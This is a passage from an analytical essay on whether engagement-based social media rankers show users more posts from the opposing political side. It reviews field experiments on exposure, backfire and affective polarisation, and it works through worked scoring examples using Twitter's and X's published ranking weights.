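Before and after the experiment, participants gave their opinions on ten policy statements. The researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who were offered a liberal bot ended up 0.12 points (0.11 standard deviations) more conservative than the control group. Democrats who were offered a conservative bot moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from no change.

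Reports of the study often give a much larger figure for Republicans, 0.60 points instead of 0.12. This is the estimated effect on those who answered every question about the tweets correctly, and only 53 people did. For this kind of estimate, researchers attribute the whole difference between the treatment and control groups to the people who complied. A stricter definition of compliance leaves fewer people to account for the same difference, so the estimate gets larger. The larger figure is therefore not separate evidence that reading more liberal tweets pushed Republicans further to the right.

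Other experiments have mostly failed to find backfire. Levy found none among either liberals or conservatives, and the outlets' politics had almost no effect on opinions overall (0.005 standard deviations). After adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested, Guess and colleagues found little evidence that HuffPost or Fox News changed opinions in either direction. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, an experiment with 958 people, reports "scarce boomerang effects" (backfire), even from extreme sources. Bail and colleagues themselves point out that two studies had failed to replicate earlier findings that factual corrections can backfire.

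These experiments do not show that Bail and colleagues were wrong, because their participants had a different experience, seeing messages from politicians and professional advocates, who are more polarised than ordinary voters. The researchers suspect that a dislike of elites made the reaction worse. They also cannot rule out that Republicans responded to seeing more politics of any kind, or to seeing more messages from women and members of ethnic minorities, which the liberal bot retweeted.

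Whether people choose to see opposing content may matter as much as where it comes from. Levy points out that a conservative infuriated by MSNBC would probably decline to follow it on Facebook, but might read the same material if paid by a researcher. Bail's group also asked participants to turn off Twitter's ranking so that they would see the bot's tweets. A recommended post from an account the user doesn't follow falls somewhere between the two experiments. Levy's participants chose to follow the outlets, whereas the user didn't ask for the post. But she isn't being paid to read it, as Bail's participants were, and she can scroll past it.

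None of the four experiments isolated the effect of political posts by ordinary people on the other side. Nyhan and colleagues included friends and groups, but they changed exposure to everything those sources posted, and only about 7% of content was political for the median Facebook user.

Backfire matters less to the question of understanding than the attention it has received suggests, because a Republican could become more conservative after a month of seeing liberal retweets and still understand better what liberals want.

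### Warmth, and one question close to understanding

In Levy's experiment, people offered opposing outlets ended up with slightly lower affective polarisation than people offered like-minded ones, although opinions hardly changed. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations across everyone who had an offer, and an estimated 0.06 among those who followed an outlet. On the 100-point feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 0.58 and 0.96 points respectively. By comparison, the same gap in the US population widened by 3.8 to 10.5 points between 1996 and 2016.

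The result is also less certain than you would expect from a study this large. Fewer than half of the original participants took the final survey. When Levy weighted the answers to match the US population, the estimate stayed the same but was no longer statistically significant.

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on affective polarisation or on any of their other main attitude measures. They calculated that they could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so they would probably have detected an effect of the size Levy found. The two studies' results may differ because of what people saw. Levy's participants got a few dozen extra posts from professional news outlets, most of which covered politics heavily. The Facebook users in the 2020 study got a different mix of posts of every kind, in the last weeks of a presidential campaign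 and its aftermath, when most people had long since made up their minds.

Guess and colleagues also found little effect on feelings towards the parties, but trust in the mainstream media fell whichever outlet people received, and was still lower up to a year later. In the University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust* (2021), co-author JungHwan Yang calls this the primary consequence of greater exposure to partisan news. Measuring only opinions and warmth would have missed this change, and could also miss a change in understanding.

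Levy came closest to testing whether seeing the opposing side builds understanding. One of the five parts of the affective polarisation index asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they found it "difficult to see things from" each party's point of view, and Levy took the difference between the two ratings. This part showed the largest effect in favour of opposing outlets. Without it, the effect on the index drops from 0.033 to 0.025 standard deviations.

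This is better evidence about exposure than FlipFeed's rating of understanding, because randomly assigned groups answered the same questions about the same two parties, about two months after the offer. By then only 40% said they remembered whether they had followed a page and which one, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researcher wanted. On this measure, the third link fails, because exposure to opposing news made the other side's perspective slightly easier to see.

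Levy's explanation describes something close to understanding in the full sense. Suppose a liberal supports a climate bill because it will cut emissions, and believes it will also lower prices. A party that says it cares about prices but opposes the bill then looks unreasonable to her even by its own standards. If conservative news persuades her that the bill will raise prices, she can see why a party that puts prices first would vote against it. Her opinion of the party improves, even though she may still support the bill because it will cut emissions.

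That would explain why feelings warmed but opinions didn't change, and Levy found that the improvement was in attitudes towards the opposing party. But Levy inferred the explanation from this pattern and did not test whether people had learned any of the other side's arguments. Eight questions about recent news and political figures showed little or no gain in knowledge, though people can learn an argument without learning facts such as who Michael Cohen is. The question about perspective, like FlipFeed's, is a self-report.

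Among the main outcomes of the four experiments, only Levy's question comes close to measuring understanding. Bail and colleagues reported policy opinions, Guess and colleagues reported opinions, feelings and trust, and none of the eight main measures used by Nyhan and colleagues covered whether people could see why the other side thinks as it does. None of the four research teams reported asking participants to explain an opponent's reasons and then checking the explanation with people who hold that view.

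## What a ranker trained on engagement would learn to show

Facebook's ranker showed Levy's participants less from the opposing outlets they had chosen to follow than from like-minded ones. People tend to share posts from their own side and argue with posts from the other, so whether a ranker trained on engagement would usually favour like-minded posts depends largely on how much weight the platform gives each action.

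### What people share and what they argue with

Most of the evidence that hostility draws engagement concerns posts about the other political side. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to the other side, such as "leftist" or the names of its politicians, and adjusted for follower count, links and pictures. Each extra word about the other side was associated with about 67% more shares overall, 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. Each negative emotional word was associated with about 14% more shares, while words about the author's own side made no significant difference.

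"The other side" here means the side the author opposes, whoever the reader is. A Democrat who shares a Democratic senator's attack on Republicans is therefore sharing ingroup content. Rathje and colleagues had no data on who was engaging, which matters most for "angry" reactions, whose number roughly doubled with each word about the other side. On a post like the senator's, some of these reactions presumably came from Democrats angry with Republicans, and some from Republicans angry with the senator. For those Republicans, the post was outgroup content.

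The results are also correlational. Rankers had already influenced how many people saw each post, so some of the extra sharing may be due to extra exposure.

On Twitter, 564 American politicians praised their own party more often than they criticised the other, but users liked and shared the criticism more. That pattern may not hold everywhere. Dolan (2024), in *What spreads more efficiently on Twitter*, reports that across four Spanish elections, praise for a user's own party spread more efficiently than attacks on rivals.

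People who react to posts may also have different tastes from people who only read them. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* compared 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that tweets dismissing opponents got more likes and reposts than tweets engaging with them constructively. Members of the wider public, when asked, if anything preferred the constructive tweets. A ranker learns from the people who react and applies what it has learned to anyone who resembles them, including people who seldom react.

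The best evidence on sharing of posts by the outgroup comes from *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter* (Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues, 2022), which tracked a random sample of 1.4 million users and 2,624 accounts belonging to politicians, pundits and news organisations from 2016 to 2019. About 60% of the users followed none of those accounts. Among users whom the researchers could place clearly on the left or right, about 90% of the political accounts they followed were on their own side, and they shared 13 tweets from that side for every one from the other.

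Much of that 13-to-1 ratio comes from whom people follow. Someone who follows nine ingroup accounts for every outgroup account would share at about nine to one even if she liked both sides' tweets equally. Dividing 13 by nine leaves a preference of roughly one and a half to one. This figure is imprecise because some accounts post more than others and Twitter's own ranking affected what people saw. But it is closer to what a ranker predicts, which is the chance that someone will share a post once they are shown it.

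When people did share a tweet from the other side, they often did so to answer it. Liberals added a comment to 37% of the outgroup tweets they shared and conservatives to 33%, compared with 8% and 6% for ingroup tweets. A classifier trained by Wojcieszak and colleagues labelled 63% of the comments on outgroup tweets as negative. A platform that logs every share alike would count these critical shares as recommendations.

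Replies may cross party lines more readily than shares do, at least from Republicans to Democrats. In one set of American political posts, Republicans wrote a large majority of the replies to Democrats, while Democrats wrote only a minority of the replies to Republicans. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that X users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But the researchers compared posts with users' personal values, such as humility and hedonism, and posts from a user's own political side can conflict with those values too.

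### An experiment that hid toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the effect of hostility regardless of who wrote it or whom it was aimed at. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After the first two weeks, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, without telling them. It hid anything that a classifier predicted more than 30% of people would call toxic, which was about 7% of what the group would have seen in the browser.

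An index of engagement, which combined time spent, posts viewed, reactions, clicks and advertisements seen, fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. The effects were weaker on Twitter and weakest on YouTube. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, such as Reddit.

One objection is that hiding anything from a feed built for engagement might reduce engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues partly answer this with a survey experiment of 4,120 people, who read posts the researchers had chosen. Those who got more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, though this took time and earned them nothing. The researchers think toxicity makes people curious.

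Training a ranker on engagement would therefore favour keeping toxic posts in the feed, but only weakly. The effect also differs between platforms, since Stray and colleagues found that time on X rose slightly when their rankers favoured less divisive posts. The toxicity experiment is relevant to outgroup content only if the outgroup posts people see are more toxic than the ingroup posts they would replace. The experiment did not sort posts by political side, so it does not show whether they are.

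### Turning predictions into a score

Twitter published its ranking weights in 2023, the first time a major platform had done so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Negative feedback, which covers asking to see less of something and muting or blocking its author, had a weight of −74. Leaving out the formula's other terms, the score is:

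score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 74 × P(negative feedback)

P stands for the predicted probability that the user will take the action. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an unofficial guide, quotes Twitter's explanation that it first set the weights so that each kind of action would contribute about equally to the score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Replies are much rarer than likes, so they needed a larger weight to contribute as much.

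Suppose the ranker is choosing between three posts for our Democrat. In the first, another Democrat defends the carbon tax. In the second, a Republican mocks it. In the third, the commentator claims that Republicans would happily watch the planet burn for a tax cut. The probabilities below are invented, and the number after each arrow is the probability multiplied by its weight.

| Action | Weight | Democrat defends the tax | Republican mocks the tax | Democrat attacks Republicans |
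|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 → 0.050 | 0.01 → 0.005 | 0.12 → 0.060 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 → 0.020 | 0.002 → 0.002 | 0.04 → 0.040 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 → 0.068 | 0.02 → 0.270 | 0.012 → 0.162 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.0002 → −0.015 | 0.001 → −0.074 | 0.0002 → −0.015 |
| **Score** | | **0.123** | **0.203** | **0.247** |

The ranker places the Republican's post above the Democrat's defence of the tax, even though our Democrat is far less likely to engage with it. For every 100 times each post is shown to her, the ranker predicts a total of 12.5 likes, reposts and replies for the Democrat's post and only 3.2 for the Republican's. But she is four times as likely to reply to the Republican, and the ranker gives one reply as much weight as 27 likes.

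A small change in the predicted chance of negative feedback can reverse this result. If that chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 for the Republican's post, the post's score falls to 0.055 and the Democrat's defence of the tax ranks above it. The order changes at about 2.1 in 1,000. One block or mute cancels five or six replies, so a ranker with these weights would favour the other side's posts only for people who argue with them much more often than they hide them.

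A platform can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 3 in 1,000 using one person's behaviour, because she would have to see thousands of such posts first. The ranker has to estimate her rate from users who resemble her, so whether she sees the Republican's joke may depend on how often other Democrats have muted people who make similar jokes.

The choice of weights matters just as much. Li and Gao note that X published new weights in August 2026 that cut the reply weight to 5.0. If only that weight changes in the example, the Democrat's defence of the tax scores 0.080 and the Republican's post scores 0.033. The commentator's attack ranks first under either reply weight because it draws likes and reposts as well as replies, and few people on her side hide it.

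Twitter's formula also had a term for back-and-forth arguments. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that a reply the post's author engaged with counted as much as 150 likes, so its weight was 75. If the ranker predicted a 1 in 1,000 chance that our Democrat would reply to the Republican's post and get a response from him, that would add 0.075 to the post's score, slightly more than the negative feedback subtracts.

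A post's audience does not grow in proportion to its score. The Knight First Amendment Institute makes this point about paying subscribers, whose tweets had their scores multiplied by two to four. Their reach could grow by more or less than that, depending on the user and the tweet. In the example, it matters which post comes first, but not by how much.

### An average over a feed and a prediction for a post

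FlipFeed's volunteers engaged 37% more with opposing feeds than with same-side ones. There are several reasons not to put that figure directly into a ranking formula, as if each outgroup post had a 37% higher chance of a response.

Part of the increase came from people spending 29% more time on opposing feeds, so their engagements per minute rose by only about 6%. We can't tell from the averages for engagements and time how much the chance of engaging with any one tweet rose. It would have risen by the full 37% if people read the same number of tweets more slowly, but hardly at all if they used the extra time to scroll past more tweets.

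Novelty may explain much of FlipFeed's extra engagement, but it matters less in a feed that people use every day. If a user's interest fades, her more recent behaviour will lower the ranker's predictions of her engagement.

The most important difference is that a ranker fills a feed from the top of a list, so each side's highest-scoring posts matter more than its typical ones. Suppose a feed has room for ten posts and the pool holds 100 from each side. If every ingroup post scores 0.12, while 90 outgroup posts score 0.05 and the other ten score 0.30, outgroup posts fill all ten places even though they average only 0.075. If instead every outgroup post scores 0.13, while 80 ingroup posts score 0.05 and the other 20 score 0.35, no outgroup posts make the feed, even though the ingroup average is lower, at 0.11.

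So even if FlipFeed's result is right, a ranker could still show very little outgroup content. Or people could find most outgroup posts dull and still get a feed full of the exceptions. Ranking also affects which kinds of outgroup posts appear. Under the 2023 weights, the ones that reach the top are mostly those that people want to reply to. The propane user's account of his forty-mile drive might be among them, but a joke mocking the reader seems more likely.

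Finally, FlipFeed's figure counts every action equally, whereas Twitter's formula gave a like 0.5 points and a reply 13.5. A user could like ten posts from her own side and reply to one from the other, which would give the ingroup more actions but the outgroup a higher score. Without separate rates for each action, we cannot work out which side's posts a ranker would place higher.

### From one angry reply to more of the same

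The usual worry about engagement ranking is a feedback loop. A friend reposts a Republican's joke about electric cars, and our Democrat writes an angry reply. The platform logs a reply. After the next round of training, its models predict a higher chance that she will reply to similar posts, and a slightly higher chance that users like her will.

Her reply can also change which posts the ranker chooses from. If the platform uses her past engagement to find candidates, it may add more posts like the joke from accounts she does not follow. Some of them score high enough to appear in her feed, and when she replies to one, the process repeats.

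Prediction alone would not keep increasing the number of jokes in her feed. Suppose she replies to one such joke in fifty, and the ranker starts by predicting one in two hundred. Her replies will raise the prediction, and the feed will show her more jokes. Once the prediction reaches one in fifty, replies will arrive about as often as predicted and stop raising it. The number of jokes will then keep rising only if her behaviour changes, for example if she gets into the habit of arguing. If she gets tired of the jokes and scrolls past, the prediction will fall, and a mute would lower it faster.

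The loop has a less obvious effect on posts she has never seen. If the ranker overestimates her interest in a kind of post, it can correct the estimate when she ignores the posts it shows her, but if it underestimates her interest, it doesn't show her those posts and gets no evidence of the error. For example, she might have replied to the propane user with real questions, but if the ranker has learned about Republicans mainly from jokes, it may never show her that user's post.

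The toxicity experiment offers a little evidence on how quickly feeds adjust to a person's reactions. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts from one group, so its members could not react to them there. If the platforms had been adjusting quickly to each person's reactions, they should have started sending that group fewer toxic posts. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that the posts sent to the two groups, before any were hidden, were equally toxic on average. This evidence is limited because participants still saw toxic posts on their phones, where they did much of their browsing, and the platforms could keep learning from other users.

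Authors respond to ranking too. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people who post learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what is available for anyone to see. Clementson's subject is misinformation, but the argument applies here too. If replies from angry Democrats bring a Republican a larger audience, he has a reason to write more jokes and fewer explanations. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers would not detect this effect, because it gives authors no reason to change what they write.

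### Longer visits that leave users worse off

The loop matters mainly because engagement can be a poor guide to what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can happen even when a platform cares only about its users' wellbeing. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

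In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, there is a probability q that her reflective side still wants to see more. Until it has had enough, each post is worth v to it on average, and after that posts are worth nothing. There is also a probability p that a post grips her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next one whether or not she wants to. If the time she spends on a post would be worth 1 elsewhere, these assumptions give:

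expected posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line comes from the posts she wanted to see, and the second from the posts she kept scrolling through afterwards. Those extra posts lengthen the visit and reduce its benefit. With v set to 2, some invented values for p and q show how much this can matter.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
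|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| More gripping | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 0.95 | 0.50 | 21 | 19 |

A platform that measured only the length of visits would count both changes as large improvements of about the same size. If it made the gripping feed even more gripping, with p at 0.95, visits would last 29 posts and the net benefit would be −9. A user who could foresee this would stop visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who spend hours on a platform sometimes delete their accounts without warning.

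In the model, whether impulsive engagement is harmful depends on which kind of content the platform moves towards as it tries to lengthen visits. Outgroup posts could be of either kind, since a Republican's insult might raise p, while a good explanation of his views might raise q or v.

Other models add the profit motive. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by advertising can gain by displaying content that harms users, as long as that content goes with more time on the platform. Under subscriptions the incentive disappears, because harmful content makes people less willing to pay, but this result assumes that users don't value the platform more when others are on it. Competition may not help. In *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026), two unequal platforms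 never reach the best outcome for users, and when people leave the dominant one, both can end up showing more harmful content.

The toxicity researchers also looked for this divergence in practice by asking survey participants how much money they would want for reading more posts like the ones they had seen. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount, and participants found the post with swearing more entertaining than the clean version. So even among toxic posts, engagement only sometimes conflicts with what people want.

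These models and measures all concern what is good for users in their own judgement, which is not the same as understanding. Our Democrat might decide on reflection that she would rather not see Republicans in her feed at all, and be worse informed about them as a result. She might also learn something from an exchange she regrets having. The models support the general claim that more engagement need not mean a better feed, but they do not predict that outgroup posts in particular will draw engagement without building understanding.

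### Why the feed might fill with the user's own side instead

There is a reasonable argument that a ranker would instead make the feed more like-minded, because people like and share posts from their own side and the ranker would learn this. *Skewed perspectives* trained models on real Twitter behaviour to predict engagement, and found that maximising it favoured posts similar to those a user had already engaged with and reduced exposure to alternative perspectives.

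*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from simulations and from experiments with hundreds of people. Participants saw a ranked list of news articles, clicked on one, and could then "highlight" it, which stood for liking or sharing. Each click gave an article one point of popularity. In the simulations with the strongest reward for engagement, a highlighted article got 101 points instead of one. With full personalisation, each reader's list counted only points from others with the same political leaning (left, centre or right).

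People mostly clicked on articles that shared their own stance, and people with extreme views highlighted articles more often. When rewards and personalisation were both strong, a few very active readers could push extreme articles to the top of the list for everyone on their side. Moderate readers then clicked on those articles partly because they were at the top. Both the left and the right ended up reading more extreme articles, which widened the gap between what the two sides read.

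Participants in the experiment could only choose an article and endorse it, and people favour their own side when they do either. They could not post an angry reply or mute anyone, so the experiment does not test what happens when a platform gives most of its weight to replies.

Li and Gao include replies in their simulation of Twitter's 2023 ranker, but treat them as signs of thought. They argue that posts linking to unreliable sources spread so well because the ranker uses a weighted sum, which lets quick likes and reposts make up for a lack of replies. In their data from the 2024 US election, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46% for posts linking to mainstream ones. They propose holding a post back until the ranker expects enough replies and quotes.

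That may work well against misinformation, but in the carbon tax example it would help the Republican's joke. A reply takes more effort than a like, but it can still be an insult. One version of the proposal multiplies the part of the score from replies and quotes by (1 + k × the part from likes and reposts). Leaving out negative feedback, the joke scores nearly four times as high as the Democrat's defence of the tax when k is 1, compared with about twice as high under the ordinary weighted sum.

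The opposing predictions are compatible once we separate the actions. Using the 2023 weights, an outgroup post outranks an ingroup post when:

13.5 × extra replies > 0.5 × missing likes + 1 × missing reposts + 74 × extra negative feedback

"Extra" and "missing" are differences between the two posts' predicted probabilities. In the example, the left side is about 0.20 and the right side about 0.12. For a Democrat with the same tastes who never replies to anybody, both reply probabilities are zero, so the Democratic post defending the tax scores 0.055 and the Republican's joke scores −0.067. If the ranker can tell the two women apart, the same formula would show more posts by Republicans to the one who argues than to the one who only reads.

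An engagement ranker will therefore tend to show more outgroup content if replies or time spent carry a lot of weight, the user keeps responding to the other side without muting it, and the pool of posts it ranks includes some from that side. It will tend to show more ingroup content if likes and reposts dominate the score, or if negative feedback carries a heavy penalty and people use it freely.

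Attacks on the outgroup by the user's own side do well under most of these conditions. They are usually in the pool already, because people follow the accounts that write them. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that they attract shares and comments, and a reader has little reason to mute someone she agrees with. On the behavioural evidence, an engagement ranker is most likely to promote this kind of political post, which is about the outgroup but comes from the user's own side.

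## What real rankers optimise besides engagement

In the carbon tax example, the ranker ordered three posts using only four predicted actions. Real rankers also use who follows whom, whether a post looks unsafe or low-quality, whether it is political, and how users would answer a survey about it. Any of these can stop an outgroup post from reaching someone who would have engaged with it. If that happens often, FlipFeed's result doesn't reliably indicate what platforms show.

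Much of the public evidence on these additions comes from Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues' *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). They held a day-long workshop with 18 people from large platforms, universities and a research institute, then compared the participants' claims with published and leaked company documents. Participants did not name their companies when reporting findings, so it is often unclear which platform a finding comes from.

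### The reactions X counts against a post

X published its ranking code in stages during 2026. Its documentation describes a model based on Grok, the company's own AI. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the order also depended on weights that engineers had tuned, which the May code used to add up 22 predicted actions. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), X added the working weights and the code for its filters on 13 August.

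The table combines two unofficial readings of the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* covers the August release, and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* covers the early December release. Both writers used AI to go through the files. A dash means neither gives a figure.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 5 | – |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
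| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | – |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 |
| Block the author | – | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

A likely block lowers a post's score about half as much as a likely mute, so the penalties don't follow the severity of the reaction. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weights also account for how rare each action is.

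These terms reduce outgroup content if people hide more posts from the other side than from their own. Under the 2023 weights, one predicted rejection cancelled five or six predicted replies. Under the August weights, one "not interested" cancels between eight and nine (43.2 ÷ 5). When the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the post's score into a narrow band just above zero, which ranks the post below every post with a positive total.

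FlipFeed recorded clicks, likes, retweets and replies, but not whether participants wanted to hide what they saw. A volunteer who replied to two conservative tweets but wanted to mute their authors would have counted as more engaged. X's ranker would probably have scored the next such tweet lower for her.

Partisans can also use these controls against each other. X's formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will report a post, so it does not deduct points for each report. But a reporting campaign could still affect X's training data or trigger its moderation systems. Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms capping such signals because users had learned to exploit them.

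X's published code does not fully show how it ranks posts. Mick found that the code has labels for posts that fish for replies, and that predicted replies would add nothing to a labelled post's score. The public files lack the final switch that would put this into effect. Outsiders can run the ranker, according to an interview with X's Keith Coleman reprinted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, but they cannot reproduce a user's feed without her history and the posts X retrieved for her. In July Elon Musk promised that third parties would check the live system against the published code, as TechNews reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, outsiders cannot confirm that X ranks posts as the code describes.

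### Extra hurdles for strangers

When a post comes from an account the user does not follow, X multiplies its score by 0.75. Wojcieszak and colleagues found that partisans mostly follow political accounts on their own side, so this reduction probably applies more often to outgroup posts. In our Democrat's pool, a Republican politician's post is more likely than a Democratic politician's to come from an account she does not follow.

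Reposts by accounts she follows get the same discount, so she is also less likely to see Republicans' posts that her friends share.

Safety filters add to the gap. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that X applies to strangers' posts but not to posts from followed accounts. X accepts more false alarms when it recommends strangers' posts, because the user never asked to see them. Mick reports that when X labels a post as insulting people, it never shows that post in the For You feeds of non-followers. X would then block an insult from a Republican our Democrat doesn't follow, but an insult aimed at Republicans by a commentator she follows could still get through. The filter reduces hostile content from the outgroup but leaves much of the hostile content about it.

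These hurdles make over-serving less likely but don't rule it out. If her Following feed has no Republican posts, recommending even one is an increase.

X's rule against repetitive authors can work in the other direction. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit a simple formula for an author's nth post:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

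Suppose the Democratic commentator has four posts in the pool, each scoring 0.20, and a Republican stranger has one scoring 0.15. The discount reduces the stranger's score to 0.113, which would put that post last. But the rule leaves the commentator's posts at 0.200, 0.125, 0.088 and 0.069, so the stranger's post moves up to third. The rule raises the amount of outgroup content when a few prolific authors on the user's own side dominate the pool, and lowers it when a single Republican provocateur supplies most of the outgroup posts.

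X also reorders roughly the top 150 posts to avoid showing too many similar ones. The effect on outgroup content depends on which posts the model counts as similar. If it counts two posts about the carbon tax as near-duplicates regardless of their conclusions, the Republican's post could lose its place to the Democrat's. If it separates posts by political community, the reordering would help the Republican's post.

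X accounts for advertisers' preferences after ranking posts. It classifies posts by whether an advertiser would object to appearing beside them, and can reorder them so that advertisements appear next to safe ones. This probably moves angry political posts from both sides without removing many. Advertising has a larger effect by giving platforms an incentive to keep people scrolling, which favours outgroup content only where that content holds their attention.

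### More weight for friends, and a claim about ragebait

On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" to show people more posts from mutual follows (accounts that follow each other). According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), Bier said the ranker had lacked this information, which made the replies under people's posts feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize".

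In the August code, the change adds a bonus of 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, but only for original posts by mutual follows. Suppose a friend of our Democrat writes the defence of the carbon tax, and a Republican stranger writes the joke. The Democrat has a 0.5% chance of replying to her friend and a 2% chance of replying to the stranger.

| | Friend's post | Stranger's post |
|---|---|---|
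| Points from predicted replies, without the bonus | 0.005 × 5 = 0.025 | 0.02 × 5 × 0.75 = 0.075 |
| Points from predicted replies, with the bonus | 0.005 × 20 = 0.100 | 0.02 × 5 × 0.75 = 0.075 |

Without the bonus, the stranger's post scores higher on predicted replies as long as she is at least a third more likely to reply to it, but with the bonus she has to be more than five times as likely. The bonus greatly changes the part of the formula that favoured the Republican's joke in 2023.

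The bonus doesn't depend on politics, so if her Republican cousin follows her back, his posts get it too. It probably reduces outgroup content for most partisans, because their friends tend to be on their own side, but more of what remains would come from people they know rather than strangers. She may take her cousin's reasons for opposing the tax more seriously than a stranger's, though X has published nothing that tests this.

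In August, Bier, who had by then left the role, made a stronger claim in response to press coverage of a study that compared X's feeds with users' stated values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as writing that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction), and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. He said X had therefore given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

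The first half is a valuable admission because it comes from someone who ran the product and goes against the company's interest. It also describes the same loop that starts with our Democrat's angry reply, and it answers an argument in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026). There, an expert suggests that X needs no political instructions in its code because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The model may well have learned that, but X decided how many points to give a predicted angry reply and could change the number.

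Bier did not give the data needed to support the second half. The published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15 times. Bier may have been describing the bonus loosely, or describing an earlier version of it. The statement does not define ragebait, give a before-and-after figure or mention a control group. X also cut the ordinary reply weight from 13.5 to 5 between the 2023 and August 2026 releases, which could also have reduced ragebait.

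A tenfold fall is possible if most users have enough friends posting to fill the top of the feed. The bonus probably does little for somebody with few mutual follows. It could even promote one sort of ragebait, since a friend's furious post about Republicans gets the bonus if our Democrat is likely to reply. X could settle this by publishing the share of posts it classed as ragebait in two randomly chosen groups, one with the bonus and one without.

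### Facebook's changing rules for politics

In 2018, Facebook moved towards "meaningful social interactions" by giving more weight to comments and to exchanges between friends and family. The company hoped to make time on Facebook more worthwhile, but it still ranked posts by predicted engagement, in a different mix. In a company test reported by Cunningham and colleagues, the change raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 users found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it.

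Weighting comments favours outgroup posts that start arguments, but for most partisans this is opposed by weighting friendship, which favours the side their friends are on. In Levy's experiment, which ran in the same year, newly followed opposing outlets got a smaller share of the feed than like-minded ones, so on Facebook the effect of weighting comments evidently did not outweigh the effect of weighting friendship.

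The Washington Post reported in 2021, from internal documents, that Facebook had once given every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, but had cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero by September 2020. That should lower the ranking of both political posts that anger readers on the other side and attacks on the outgroup that anger readers on the author's own side.

In 2021 the company went further with political posts, and said it would "take away all weight" that came from predicting a comment or a share. Applying the same rule to the carbon tax example, with Twitter's 2023 weights for everything else, gives these scores:

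| Post | All actions | Without replies and reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat defends the tax | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Republican mocks the tax | 0.203 | −0.069 |
| Democrat attacks Republicans | 0.247 | 0.045 |

The Republican's joke drops to the bottom, because replies were the only reason it ranked well. The attack on Republicans stays on top, because our Democrat likes it and seldom hides it. Under a rule of this kind, arguing with the other side no longer makes the feed show more of its posts, but the feed can still fill with complaints about the other side.

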